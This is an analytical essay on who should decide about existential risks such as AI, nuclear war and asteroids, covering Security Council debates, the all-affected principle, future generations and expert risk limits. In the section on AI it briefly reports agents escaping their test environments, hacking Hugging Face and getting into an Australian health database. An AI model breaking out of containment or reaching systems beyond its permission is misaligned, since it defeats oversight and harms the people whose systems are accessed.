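# Global participation in decisions on existential risk: including regions and cultures without capture by narrow interests

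## Who decides about existential risks today

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. Discussions usually cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, large asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Everyone faces these risks, but a fairly small number of governments, companies and experts make the decisions that raise or lower them. Proposals for global participation would give the rest of the world a say in those decisions. The difficulty is that a decision-making body can exclude most of the people it affects, or can serve a few interests even if it admits everyone.

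### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The Council had also discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the 2026 meeting as the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. France called the meeting while it held the Council's monthly presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it.

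Fifteen states have seats on the UN Security Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can veto a substantive resolution. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. *Security Council*, a UN explainer by Mishra, lists the elected members in 2026 as Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. More than 50 member states have never served on the Council.

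Four outsiders briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported what each of them wanted:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN AI Panel, a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
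- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common tests, and methods by which states could verify each other's commitments.
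- Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models, suggested making companies disclose full records of what their AI agents do. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own.) He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, to spread control beyond a few firms and countries.

The states disagreed about what should follow. Barrot wanted an international framework, China's ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and the United States opposed a global regulatory body (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be inclusive, consensus-based and intergovernmental (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, in Chinese). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments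 could not hand the protection of their people to private companies (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She added that they should not simply receive standards they had too little part in shaping. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported her remarks alongside similar ones from leaders across Africa, Asia and Latin America.

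Her country was a member of the Council when she said this, so it could speak and vote there, while nearly 180 other states had no seat that day. A shortage of seats therefore cannot be the whole problem.

### Five terms

An *existential risk*, as defined above, threatens extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An AI system that permanently took control away from people would be an example. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to human wellbeing on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover, so the term also covers a pandemic that killed tens of millions and then ended. All existential risks are global catastrophic risks, and the same institutions tend to deal with both because nobody can be sure beforehand how bad a nuclear war or an epidemic will get.

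*Formal inclusion* is the right to attend, speak or vote under a body's rules. A country outside the Security Council has limited formal inclusion when the Council lets it take part, without a vote, in a discussion that affects its interests. *Effective participation* is the ability to shape the agenda and the outcome. France shaped at least the agenda in September 2026, when it used its month chairing the Council to hold a meeting on AI.

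*Capture* means steering a public decision away from the general interest and towards that of a narrow group, such as an industry, a funder, a state or a school of experts. It would be capture if a pandemic agency dropped a laboratory safety rule because the laboratories paid its advisers. A company that argues for its own interests in public has captured a decision only if the decision moves away from the general interest and towards the company's.

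### The bodies that decide now

No one institution covers all these risks. The table gives, for each, the international body that comes closest to deciding.

| Risk | Main body | Members | Decision rule | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | UN Security Council | 15 states, 5 of them permanent | Nine votes in favour and no veto | Yes, all UN member states |
| Biological threats | Conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | Consensus in practice | The treaty binds its parties but provides no inspectors |
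| Climate | Conference of the Parties to the UN climate convention | Nearly all states | Consensus | Partly: under the Paris Agreement countries must set targets but face no penalty for missing them |
| Asteroids | Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) | 20 members, mostly space agencies | Consensus | No, it advises |
| AI | None with authority; the UN AI Dialogue is the widest forum | Open to all UN member states | None, as it is a forum for discussion | No |

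Under the consensus rule, which appears three times in the table, a decision passes only if no member objects. The two bodies with nearly universal membership both work this way, and neither has much power to compel states. The one body that can bind every state has fifteen members. Five rows are too few to establish a general rule, but this pattern is roughly what one would expect, because states accept a body that can give them orders only if they can block it or had little choice about its design.

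Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each state's own leaders decide whether to use them. The Council deals with the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and has sanctioned North Korea for that reason. It cannot sanction its five permanent members, all of them nuclear powers, because each has a veto. Agreement has become harder even on matters where the five have less at stake. Mishra counts seven vetoes in 2023 and eight in 2024, compared with one or two a year, and sometimes none, in the period after the Cold War.

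Responsibility for biological threats is divided between institutions. The convention in the table bans biological weapons, while the World Health Organization handles disease outbreaks. Its member states can adopt health regulations by vote, but any of them may then opt out.

Including every country also does not guarantee a procedure for the worst cases. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape point out in *A system under stress* that a one per cent chance of an asteroid impact sets off a coordinated international response. Almost every country takes part in climate diplomacy, but no comparable mechanism exists for a collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north, which the three consider far more likely. They work for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds efforts to reform global governance, so they have a position to advance, but the contrast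 is easy to check.

Formal bodies have the least influence over AI. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, subject to whatever their home governments require. The consequences already cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had no seat on the Council, and no international body had approved the tests or could have refused them. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The alternatives are still limited. The United States and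 China have a narrow arrangement on AI incidents, and newer organisations, such as the Shanghai-based WAICO, which 29 countries founded in July 2026, have barely begun work.

### Two ways to fail

A body that decides about these risks can leave out the people who bear them. Asteroids are a clear example because nobody profits from an impact and the places at risk are known in advance. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025) describes the case of asteroid 2024 YR4. On 29 January 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 1.3 per cent. That was above the threshold for an international warning, and the UN's space office notified every member state for the first time. The possible impact zone crossed the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. An asteroid of that size, about 60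 metres across, could cause severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1 per cent before further observations reduced it to 0.004 per cent on 24 February.

If the danger had been real, SMPAG would have drawn up the options for deflecting the asteroid. Its terms of reference task it with building consensus on recommendations and proposing plans to the international community (SMPAG, 2019). Membership is open to space agencies and other government bodies that can contribute to a mission, and members pay their own costs (SMPAG, 2021). A country under the asteroid's path with no such body gets the warning but has no seat in the group that compares plans. It has an interest in those plans because a deflection that fell short could move the point of impact along the corridor from one country to another.

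The arrangement is defensible because SMPAG has, in its own words, "no decision power itself", and people who cannot fly a spacecraft may have little to add to the design of one. But if the group put forward only one workable plan three years before an impact, governments would find it hard to choose anything else.

The opposite failure is to include everyone formally while a narrow group controls the outcome. This is harder to notice because the attendance list looks inclusive. The Council meeting on AI had some of the conditions for it. Three of the four invited speakers ran companies that the proposed standards would govern, and none of the four came from a developing country. Delangue's argument for open-source AI also favored his own company, which hosts it. This does not amount to capture, since all three executives asked for more outside scrutiny of their industry, Bengio has no AI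 company to protect, and the governments in the room were free to ignore all four speakers. Still, when the people who understand a technology best also sell it, they strongly influence which remedies a council hears about, and a state with few experts of its own is badly placed to propose others.

The obvious cure for exclusion is to let everyone in, and it can make capture easier. Suppose that SMPAG admitted all 193 UN member states and kept its consensus rule. Suppose also that a rocket manufacturer wants the contract for the deflection mission, and has a 1 per cent chance of persuading any given member to block every plan that uses somebody else's rocket. If the members make up their minds independently, the chance that at least one of them will do the manufacturer's bidding is

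- with 20 members, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent;
- with 193 members, 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and real governments watch one another. Neither assumption changes the direction of the effect, because under a consensus rule each new member gives an outsider one more government to pressure. Majority voting reverses the effect, since the manufacturer would then need 11 members out of 20, or 97 out of 193, and buying 97 is much harder. Whether wider membership protects a body or exposes it therefore depends a good deal on the voting rule.

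SMPAG only advises, so if it deadlocked, the few states with suitable spacecraft could act without it. If they did, the new members' seats would give them no say in the decision.

### More countries are speaking

Governments outside the few AI powers now treat AI as their concern too. Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, closed its annual debate on 28 September 2026 by noting that 128 delegations had raised AI. Only five had done so four years earlier. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), which carried the UN's summary, puts the total number of speakers at 194, so about two in three mentioned AI.

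The count is slightly uncertain. A day later, Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) reported an analysis that found mentions of AI in the speeches of 122 countries, but a difference of six delegations does not affect the rise from five. Rahman also said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change, whereas his spokesperson said in the Anews report that nearly three-quarters of participants had raised climate. Three-quarters of 194 is about 145, so the two statements conflict unless the counts used different definitions, and the claim that AI overtook climate is best left aside.

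Many of the speeches were about power as much as safety. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its AI Panel. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", nearly the same words Wagner used in the Council.

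General Assembly speeches formally include every member state, but they don't require any company to change anything. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Council at a later debate that developing countries had had little influence over technologies that would increasingly shape their economies, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, he called on member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, with shared safety measures and independent evaluation of advanced models. His call came eight weeks after 128 delegations had raised the subject.

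The summit's co-host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, said that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's AI models in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A country can ask for this as a customer, without a seat on any council, but the company may refuse to sell on those terms.

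## Deciding who has a claim to a say

Mottley complained in Barbados that small states get no say on rules that affect them. Being affected is one ground for claiming a say, but other grounds would produce very different groups of decision-makers. Suppose a physics laboratory wants to run an experiment with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. The table shows who could claim a say in whether it goes ahead.

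| Ground for the claim | Who would get a say |
|---|---|
| The decision could affect them | Everyone alive, and perhaps everyone who would be born later |
| They have to obey the resulting rules | People under the host country's law |
| States are equal | Every government, with one voice each |
| Persons are equal | Every living adult, with one voice each |
| They contribute money or knowledge | The countries that pay for the laboratory, and physicists |

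Existing bodies differ in how they decide who has a say. The UN General Assembly relies on the equality of states, while SMPAG, the asteroid group, admits agencies that can contribute to a mission.

### Everyone a decision could affect

The all-affected principle holds that people should influence the decisions that affect them. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code, that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its consequences troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

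The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted consequences of this kind in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). His argument starts from the problem that a decision can determine whom it affects. Suppose a council must put a waste dump in one of two villages. If only the people actually affected may vote, nobody can list the voters until the council has chosen a village. The list must therefore include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the council could also spend its money on something else, perhaps in another country, so the list keeps growing. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) reports Goodin's conclusion that, ideally, almost everyone on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. Goodin admitted that this was impractical.

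Lagerspetz objects that the principle then draws no boundaries between decision-making groups, which is what people wanted it for. This objection is serious for a decision about a school budget, but it matters much less for extinction, where one would expect everyone to have a claim to a say.

The difficulty returns when we ask which decisions carry a risk of extinction. Lagerspetz's more careful version of the principle gives a say to people whose interests a decision is *likely* to affect significantly. An experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone isn't likely to affect anybody, so this version gives nobody a say in it. If we drop the word "likely", everyone in the world gets a say in any decision that could conceivably lead to catastrophe, perhaps including whether to grant a permit for a data centre. The principle doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be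 before the rest of the world has a claim, so somebody has to choose that threshold.

Where a vote is impractical, Goodin proposes compensation under international law instead. This is reasonable for pollution, but extinction would leave nobody to collect it. The case for giving people a say beforehand is therefore stronger for extinction risks than for ordinary cross-border harm.

If people have a claim to a say because a decision affects their interests, those with more at stake seem to deserve more influence. Lagerspetz points out that local elections in Sweden and Finland once worked this way, giving each person between 1 and 100 votes depending on the taxes they paid. The stakes are more equal for extinction than for almost any other subject, because each living person has one life to lose, but the burdens of preventing it are still unequal. A ban on a line of AI research would cost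 California a great deal of money, and it might deprive a country with few doctors of medical help, which matters more.

### People not yet born

If extinction affects people who would otherwise have been born, the all-affected principle appears to give them a claim too. But only people who exist now can vote in elections, which Arrhenius (2015) calls a "presentist bias" in *Democracy for the 21th Century*.

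In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed giving future generations proxies in legislatures, who would look after their interests as a trustee does for unborn heirs. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), rejects the proposal because future people could never hold such a representative to account. Lagerspetz agrees that this is not participation, since the unborn cannot authorise anyone to act for them, but accepts that a proxy might still improve the decision.

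If the people a proxy represents cannot appoint or dismiss the proxy, then in practice the proxy speaks for whoever made the appointment. Suppose the Security Council chose a commissioner for future generations. One candidate believes advanced AI will cure most diseases, and argues that future people would want it soon. Another fears losing control of it, and argues that they would want a delay. Both may be sincere, and no future person can contradict either. The Council would pick the candidate it already agreed with. Choosing the commissioner by lot, or by a large majority of states, would weaken the tie to any one government, but future people still could not appoint or dismiss the commissioner.

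Suppose, though, that perfect proxies existed. Gustaf Arrhenius does this in a chapter of Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). He gives each future person a "guardian angel" who knows that person's interests and votes for them. The weight of each vote depends on what the person has at stake. If person *i* would have welfare wᵢ(A) under option A and wᵢ(B) under option B, the weight is the size of the difference between the two. Someone who would exist under only one option counts as having zero welfare under the other. The votes for A minus the votes for B then come to

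Σ wᵢ(A) − Σ wᵢ(B).

So A wins exactly when it contains more total welfare. The voting procedure therefore picks the same option as total utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should maximize total welfare.

Some people will find the results hard to accept. Suppose option A leads to 10 billion future people with a welfare of 100 each, and option B to 2 trillion different people with a welfare of 1 each, which makes their lives barely worth living. The angels cast 1 trillion votes for A and 2 trillion for B. With enough people in B, the angels would also outvote everyone now alive. Arrhenius notes that one can treat this as a refutation of the whole scheme or as a new reason to accept the conclusion.

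All of this assumes that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If it can't, people who would exist under only one option have nothing at stake, and their angels abstain. Everyone who would be born later exists only if humanity survives, so their angels would abstain from decisions about extinction, even though they seem most necessary there.

Tännsjö's own view is close to this. He argues that large policies do not affect distant generations in the ordinary sense, because they change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so which people are born. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's estimate that, after three centuries, nobody alive would have been born if we had chosen a different policy. A person who owes a worthwhile life to a policy can hardly complain that it made them worse off. Tännsjö still thinks leaving behind badly stored nuclear waste would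 be wrong, but he treats this as a moral question for living voters to answer correctly and does not want proxies to outvote them.

His conclusion suits a real institution better than guardian angels do, even if one doubts the argument about identity. Fung and Gray describe a weaker form of influence, in which the law requires decision makers to review the effects on people who have no vote. A body could have an office for future generations with the power to demand such a review and to delay a decision until the review is public. The head of the office would still owe the job to whoever appointed them, but others could check and dispute the review.

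### Rules, states and persons

A narrower principle gives a say only to the people who must obey the result. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when, according to Lagerspetz, she argued that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Security Council resolutions bind all 193 UN member states, so the principle supports a claim by each of them, including the 178 without a seat on the Council.

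Giving a say only to people bound by a rule works badly when the danger comes from an act rather than a rule. Fung and Gray give the example of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. United States law governs him, and Americans might well approve if their own climate improved. A country that got worse storms would have no claim to a say, because nobody had given it an order. Companies that release powerful AI models put foreigners in much the same position.

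State equality is practical because the list of members already exists. But it gives Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, the same say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. It also seats a government whether or not its people chose it, and leaves out people whose state the others do not recognise. A government's interests can differ from its citizens' even over extinction. A ruler who expects to lose office unless a weapons programme succeeds may accept a risk that most of the population would refuse.

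Counting persons equally removes the advantage of living in a small country. However, Lagerspetz argues that the equal vote rests on shared citizenship of a state, not on equal interests, which citizens seldom have. There is no world state. For a body that dealt only with extinction, equal stakes seem a good enough substitute for shared citizenship. They are a weaker substitute for a body that also sets climate policy or AI standards, where some countries gain and others lose.

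Votes also protect large groups better than small ones. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population. The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority such as the Navajo may lack the votes to defend itself. She adds that people in a worldwide electorate may lack the information and media they would need to use their voice.

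Contributing to a shared effort can also give someone a claim to a say. Laura Valentini, another philosopher in Fung and Gray's survey, was living in Britain as a non-citizen when it voted to leave the European Union. She argues that she deserved a say because she helped to sustain the country's shared institutions, not because the result affected her. By the same reasoning, countries that pay for a deflection mission have a claim to help plan it. But wealthier countries can contribute more, and the organisations best able to reduce a danger are often the ones creating it. Nuclear powers know most about dismantling warheads, and AI companies know most about testing their models. Their expertise is a good reason to include them in the discussions, but it doesn't entitle them to choose how much risk everyone else should run.

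### Experts and the acceptable level of risk

The laboratory in the table has a real counterpart. Around 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States prepared to start a new particle collider, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also used evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk. For instance, cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

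The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to the way they described those limits. One group put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, and called this safe. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so the limit allowed for

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The other group's first draft described a risk limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although the same calculation gives 600,000 expected deaths. The group dropped the phrase after Kent complained, but he understood that the US government had by then authorised the experiments, partly because of the original draft.

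Kent compared these limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. Scaling that down for an accident that kills everyone gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

He then added future lives. If 10 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 100 years, another billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would tighten to 10⁻²². The unborn would then outnumber the living by ten million to one, so guardian angels who represented them and thought existence was a benefit would win any vote on extinction.

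These are limits on what the evidence could rule out, and Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero. He also took seriously the objections that his calculations mostly leave out the benefits of research and that standards this strict might stop many other activities. Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts any new risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry which killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not be excused on the grounds that many more die naturally.

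His main point, about who chooses the limit, does not depend on his numbers. He argued that an acceptable risk of global catastrophe should not depend on the personal criteria of whichever scientists a laboratory consults. He wanted general agreement on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in it.

This leaves experts to estimate the risk. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting, gives good reason not to put that estimate to a general vote. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 16 per cent. Most people would be guessing about strangelets. However, a physicist's knowledge of strangelets doesn't determine how many expected deaths a discovery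 is worth.

The two jobs partly overlap. The second group's revised limits ran from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 500,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were. Choosing one of those figures to show a government involves a judgement about caution, so the government needs to see the whole range.

### Whose values guide the advice

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the academic study of existential risk more broadly, arguing that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. This approach combines total utilitarianism with transhumanism, which holds that there is value in people becoming something more than human, and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Cremer and Kemp first made this argument in a 2021 preprint, while working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

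Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not hold these views. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men. This is thin evidence about the world's population, because philosophers don't represent the public and the make-up of an association doesn't show how many outsiders share its beliefs. Cremer and Kemp ask for much more research into what people want from the far future. Still, it would be surprising if a majority anywhere accepted all three beliefs.

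People's values affect what they count as an existential catastrophe. Under an influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity suffers one if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would then fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Later definitions refer more neutrally to humanity's potential, but people disagree about which futures would waste it. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so an international body with a mandate only to prevent extinction would have fewer disputes about values to settle than one that had to protect humanity's potential.

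The values also affect the field's advice, which reaches people in power. Cremer and Kemp note that the UN secretary-general adopted the field's ideas in a report, and that a think tank takes the field's recommendations to the British government. One of their examples is Bostrom's argument that, if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation, survival might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. Whether that surveillance would be justified depends on how much one values freedom, and expertise in extinction doesn't settle that question. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and a wider public to examine such recommendations before governments adopt them.

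Cremer and Kemp concede that a view few people hold can still be right. They argue that relying on just one moral theory is risky if nobody knows which is correct.

Specialisation is a harder problem for those who want the field to mirror public opinion. Most institutions pay little attention to extinction, while longtermists care about it deeply. If people with different moral outlooks each concentrate on the subjects they consider most important, every group may do better by its own standards than it would if all fields mirrored public opinion. Longtermists may dominate this small field, but they have very little influence over hospitals, schools or pensions.

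I find this convincing for research but much less so for policy, because worldwide surveillance would affect people who never agreed to the division of labour.

 

A defender can answer that such a policy would first have to pass through parliaments and ministries, where many other interests are represented. That fairly describes most democracies, but an international body with a small expert staff has fewer of these checks.

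Longtermists can also reply that public opinion is itself biased toward the present because it leaves out people not yet born. A field that gives those people extra attention may partly correct this bias. How much weight this reply deserves depends on whether longtermism is true, which can't be established by counting its supporters.

### A hearing, a vote or a veto

Lagerspetz concludes that being affected by a decision normally gives a person a right to be heard, which may include rights to information, to consultation, to appeal or to ask for reconsideration. Being affected does not by itself give a person an equal vote. For example, a hospital should listen to its patients, but they do not vote on how to perform an operation.

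Everyone therefore has a claim to a hearing on extinction-level risks, through some kind of representative. The body making the decision could easily grant a hearing and then ignore it, so it should also have a duty to reply. If a government objects to an experiment, for example, the body should have to publish its reasons for going ahead.

Justifying a vote requires assuming that people have equal stakes or equal standing. That assumption is plausible for decisions about whether to run a risk of killing everyone, but weak for decisions about how to measure that risk.

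The Roman maxim that what touches all must be approved by all goes further. Read literally, it gives each person a veto. A state that blocked a collider might deprive the world of some physics, but one that blocked a pandemic safeguard could keep everyone else in danger. Being affected cannot justify that power, because the others have as much at stake. A rule cannot simply allow vetoes on risks and forbid them on precautions, because some proposals are both. Cooling the planet with sulphur, for example, might prevent a climate disaster or cause one.

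The case for a veto is strongest when a plan moves danger onto a particular country, as an asteroid deflection that fell short might do. That country has more to lose than the others and could reasonably demand the power to block the plan, or at least a guarantee of evacuation and aid. The permanent members of the Security Council cannot defend their vetoes this way, because they hold them on every substantive question, whoever bears the risk. The usual defence, that the most powerful states would not accept a binding body without a veto, may be true, but bargaining power gives those states no better claim to a say than anyone else.

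## Choosing between a small group and all countries

Everyone may have a claim to be heard on extinction-level risks, but that doesn't settle how many governments should negotiate the rules. A large body may agree on very little, or agree too late. The designers of a negotiating body have to balance breadth (how many countries take part), depth (how much the agreement changes what those countries would have done without it) and speed.

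### The case for a small group

Only a few countries can build the most dangerous technologies. As Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN AI Panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover about 90 per cent of that computing power.

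The political scientist David Victor made a similar argument about climate change in 2006. A few large economies emit most of the greenhouse gases, so he expected more from bargaining among them than from talks among nearly all states. A handful of governments can work out in detail what each will do for the others, which is much harder for 193 governments to do.

Wide membership may also weaken the commitments. Suppose three countries do 90 per cent of the world's advanced AI development, and each would accept nine months of independent testing before a release. A fourth country does the rest and would accept only one month. If all four must agree, the rule is one month. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the states willing to commit to the most should therefore go first and admit others later. The three would adopt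 nine months, and the fourth might join once it had seen the rule work.

Rules have spread this way before. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* mentions a global minimum tax that rich countries first discussed among themselves and that more than 130 countries eventually backed. However, the tax gave countries an incentive to join, because members can collect some of what a non-member leaves uncollected. A country that stays out of an AI safety agreement may instead gain business.

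### The US case against global governance

The US government goes further and rejects global governance of AI altogether. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for this position at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the Security Council in September. President Donald Trump repeated it at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

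Kratsios' first argument is about accountability. He said in New Delhi that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026)). He told the Council that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*).

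He also thinks global rules would do harm. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reports his claim that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He warned that centralising control in the name of safety raises the risk that someone will use AI for tyranny.

Distrust of China strengthens the opposition. In its AI Action Plan, the administration complains that international bodies tend to favour burdensome regulation and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). Trump also wants to keep what he considers a lead of at least a year. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026).

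The warning about tyranny deserves the most weight, because anyone who wanted to control AI would have a strong reason to seize a body that could halt any AI project in the world. A narrow mandate and powers that expire would reduce the danger but not remove it.

The accountability argument holds for most uses of AI, such as marking schoolwork. It fails when an American company's mistake harms people abroad, because they can't vote out the officials who allowed it. Australians, for example, had no such vote when an OpenAI agent got into their government's health statistics.

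Established companies often cope better with regulation because they can spread the cost over more customers. But the US alternative would probably favor them too. Kratsios offered other countries packages of American technology, and the most likely suppliers are the companies that already lead the market.

The United States does coordinate with other governments. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but he was open to cooperating on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). That month Washington hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of the summit. The United States has also agreed to set up a channel with China for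 AI incidents. It therefore seems willing to use small groups that it helps to design, and seems to object mainly to wider bodies that could constrain it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is more open to oversight, provided that it takes place within the UN.

### The case for including everyone

A small group that controls a technology today may not control it for long. Adan argues that AI development gets cheaper, knowledge spreads and people put useful files online, so many more countries will eventually have capabilities that only a few have now. One government can then undo the work of the rest, for example by failing to stop someone from publishing an AI tool that helps to design biological weapons, which people everywhere can then download. Such tools need relatively little computing power, so many countries may already be able to produce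 them.

Adan also argues that states take an agreement more seriously if they helped to write it. She cites the failures of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which rich countries negotiated largely among themselves. Neither is strong evidence, because opposition inside the rich countries played a large part in both failures. The investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France walked out, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

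India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 complicates the argument further, because India sat on the committee that negotiated the treaty. India considered the terms unfair because they let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade all others to get them. It tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Adan's prediction about rival coalitions has held up better. She warned in 2023 that if Western countries left the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania) out of their discussions, China would fill the gap. Western countries had left many of these countries out. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to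 none. WAICO's founding in Shanghai fits Adan's prediction, though exclusion was probably only one reason for it, since China has its own motives for leading such a body.

### What countries outside the lead can do

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, give more specific reasons for including the Global South. They argue that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe, and they support this with four claims that have held up to different degrees since.

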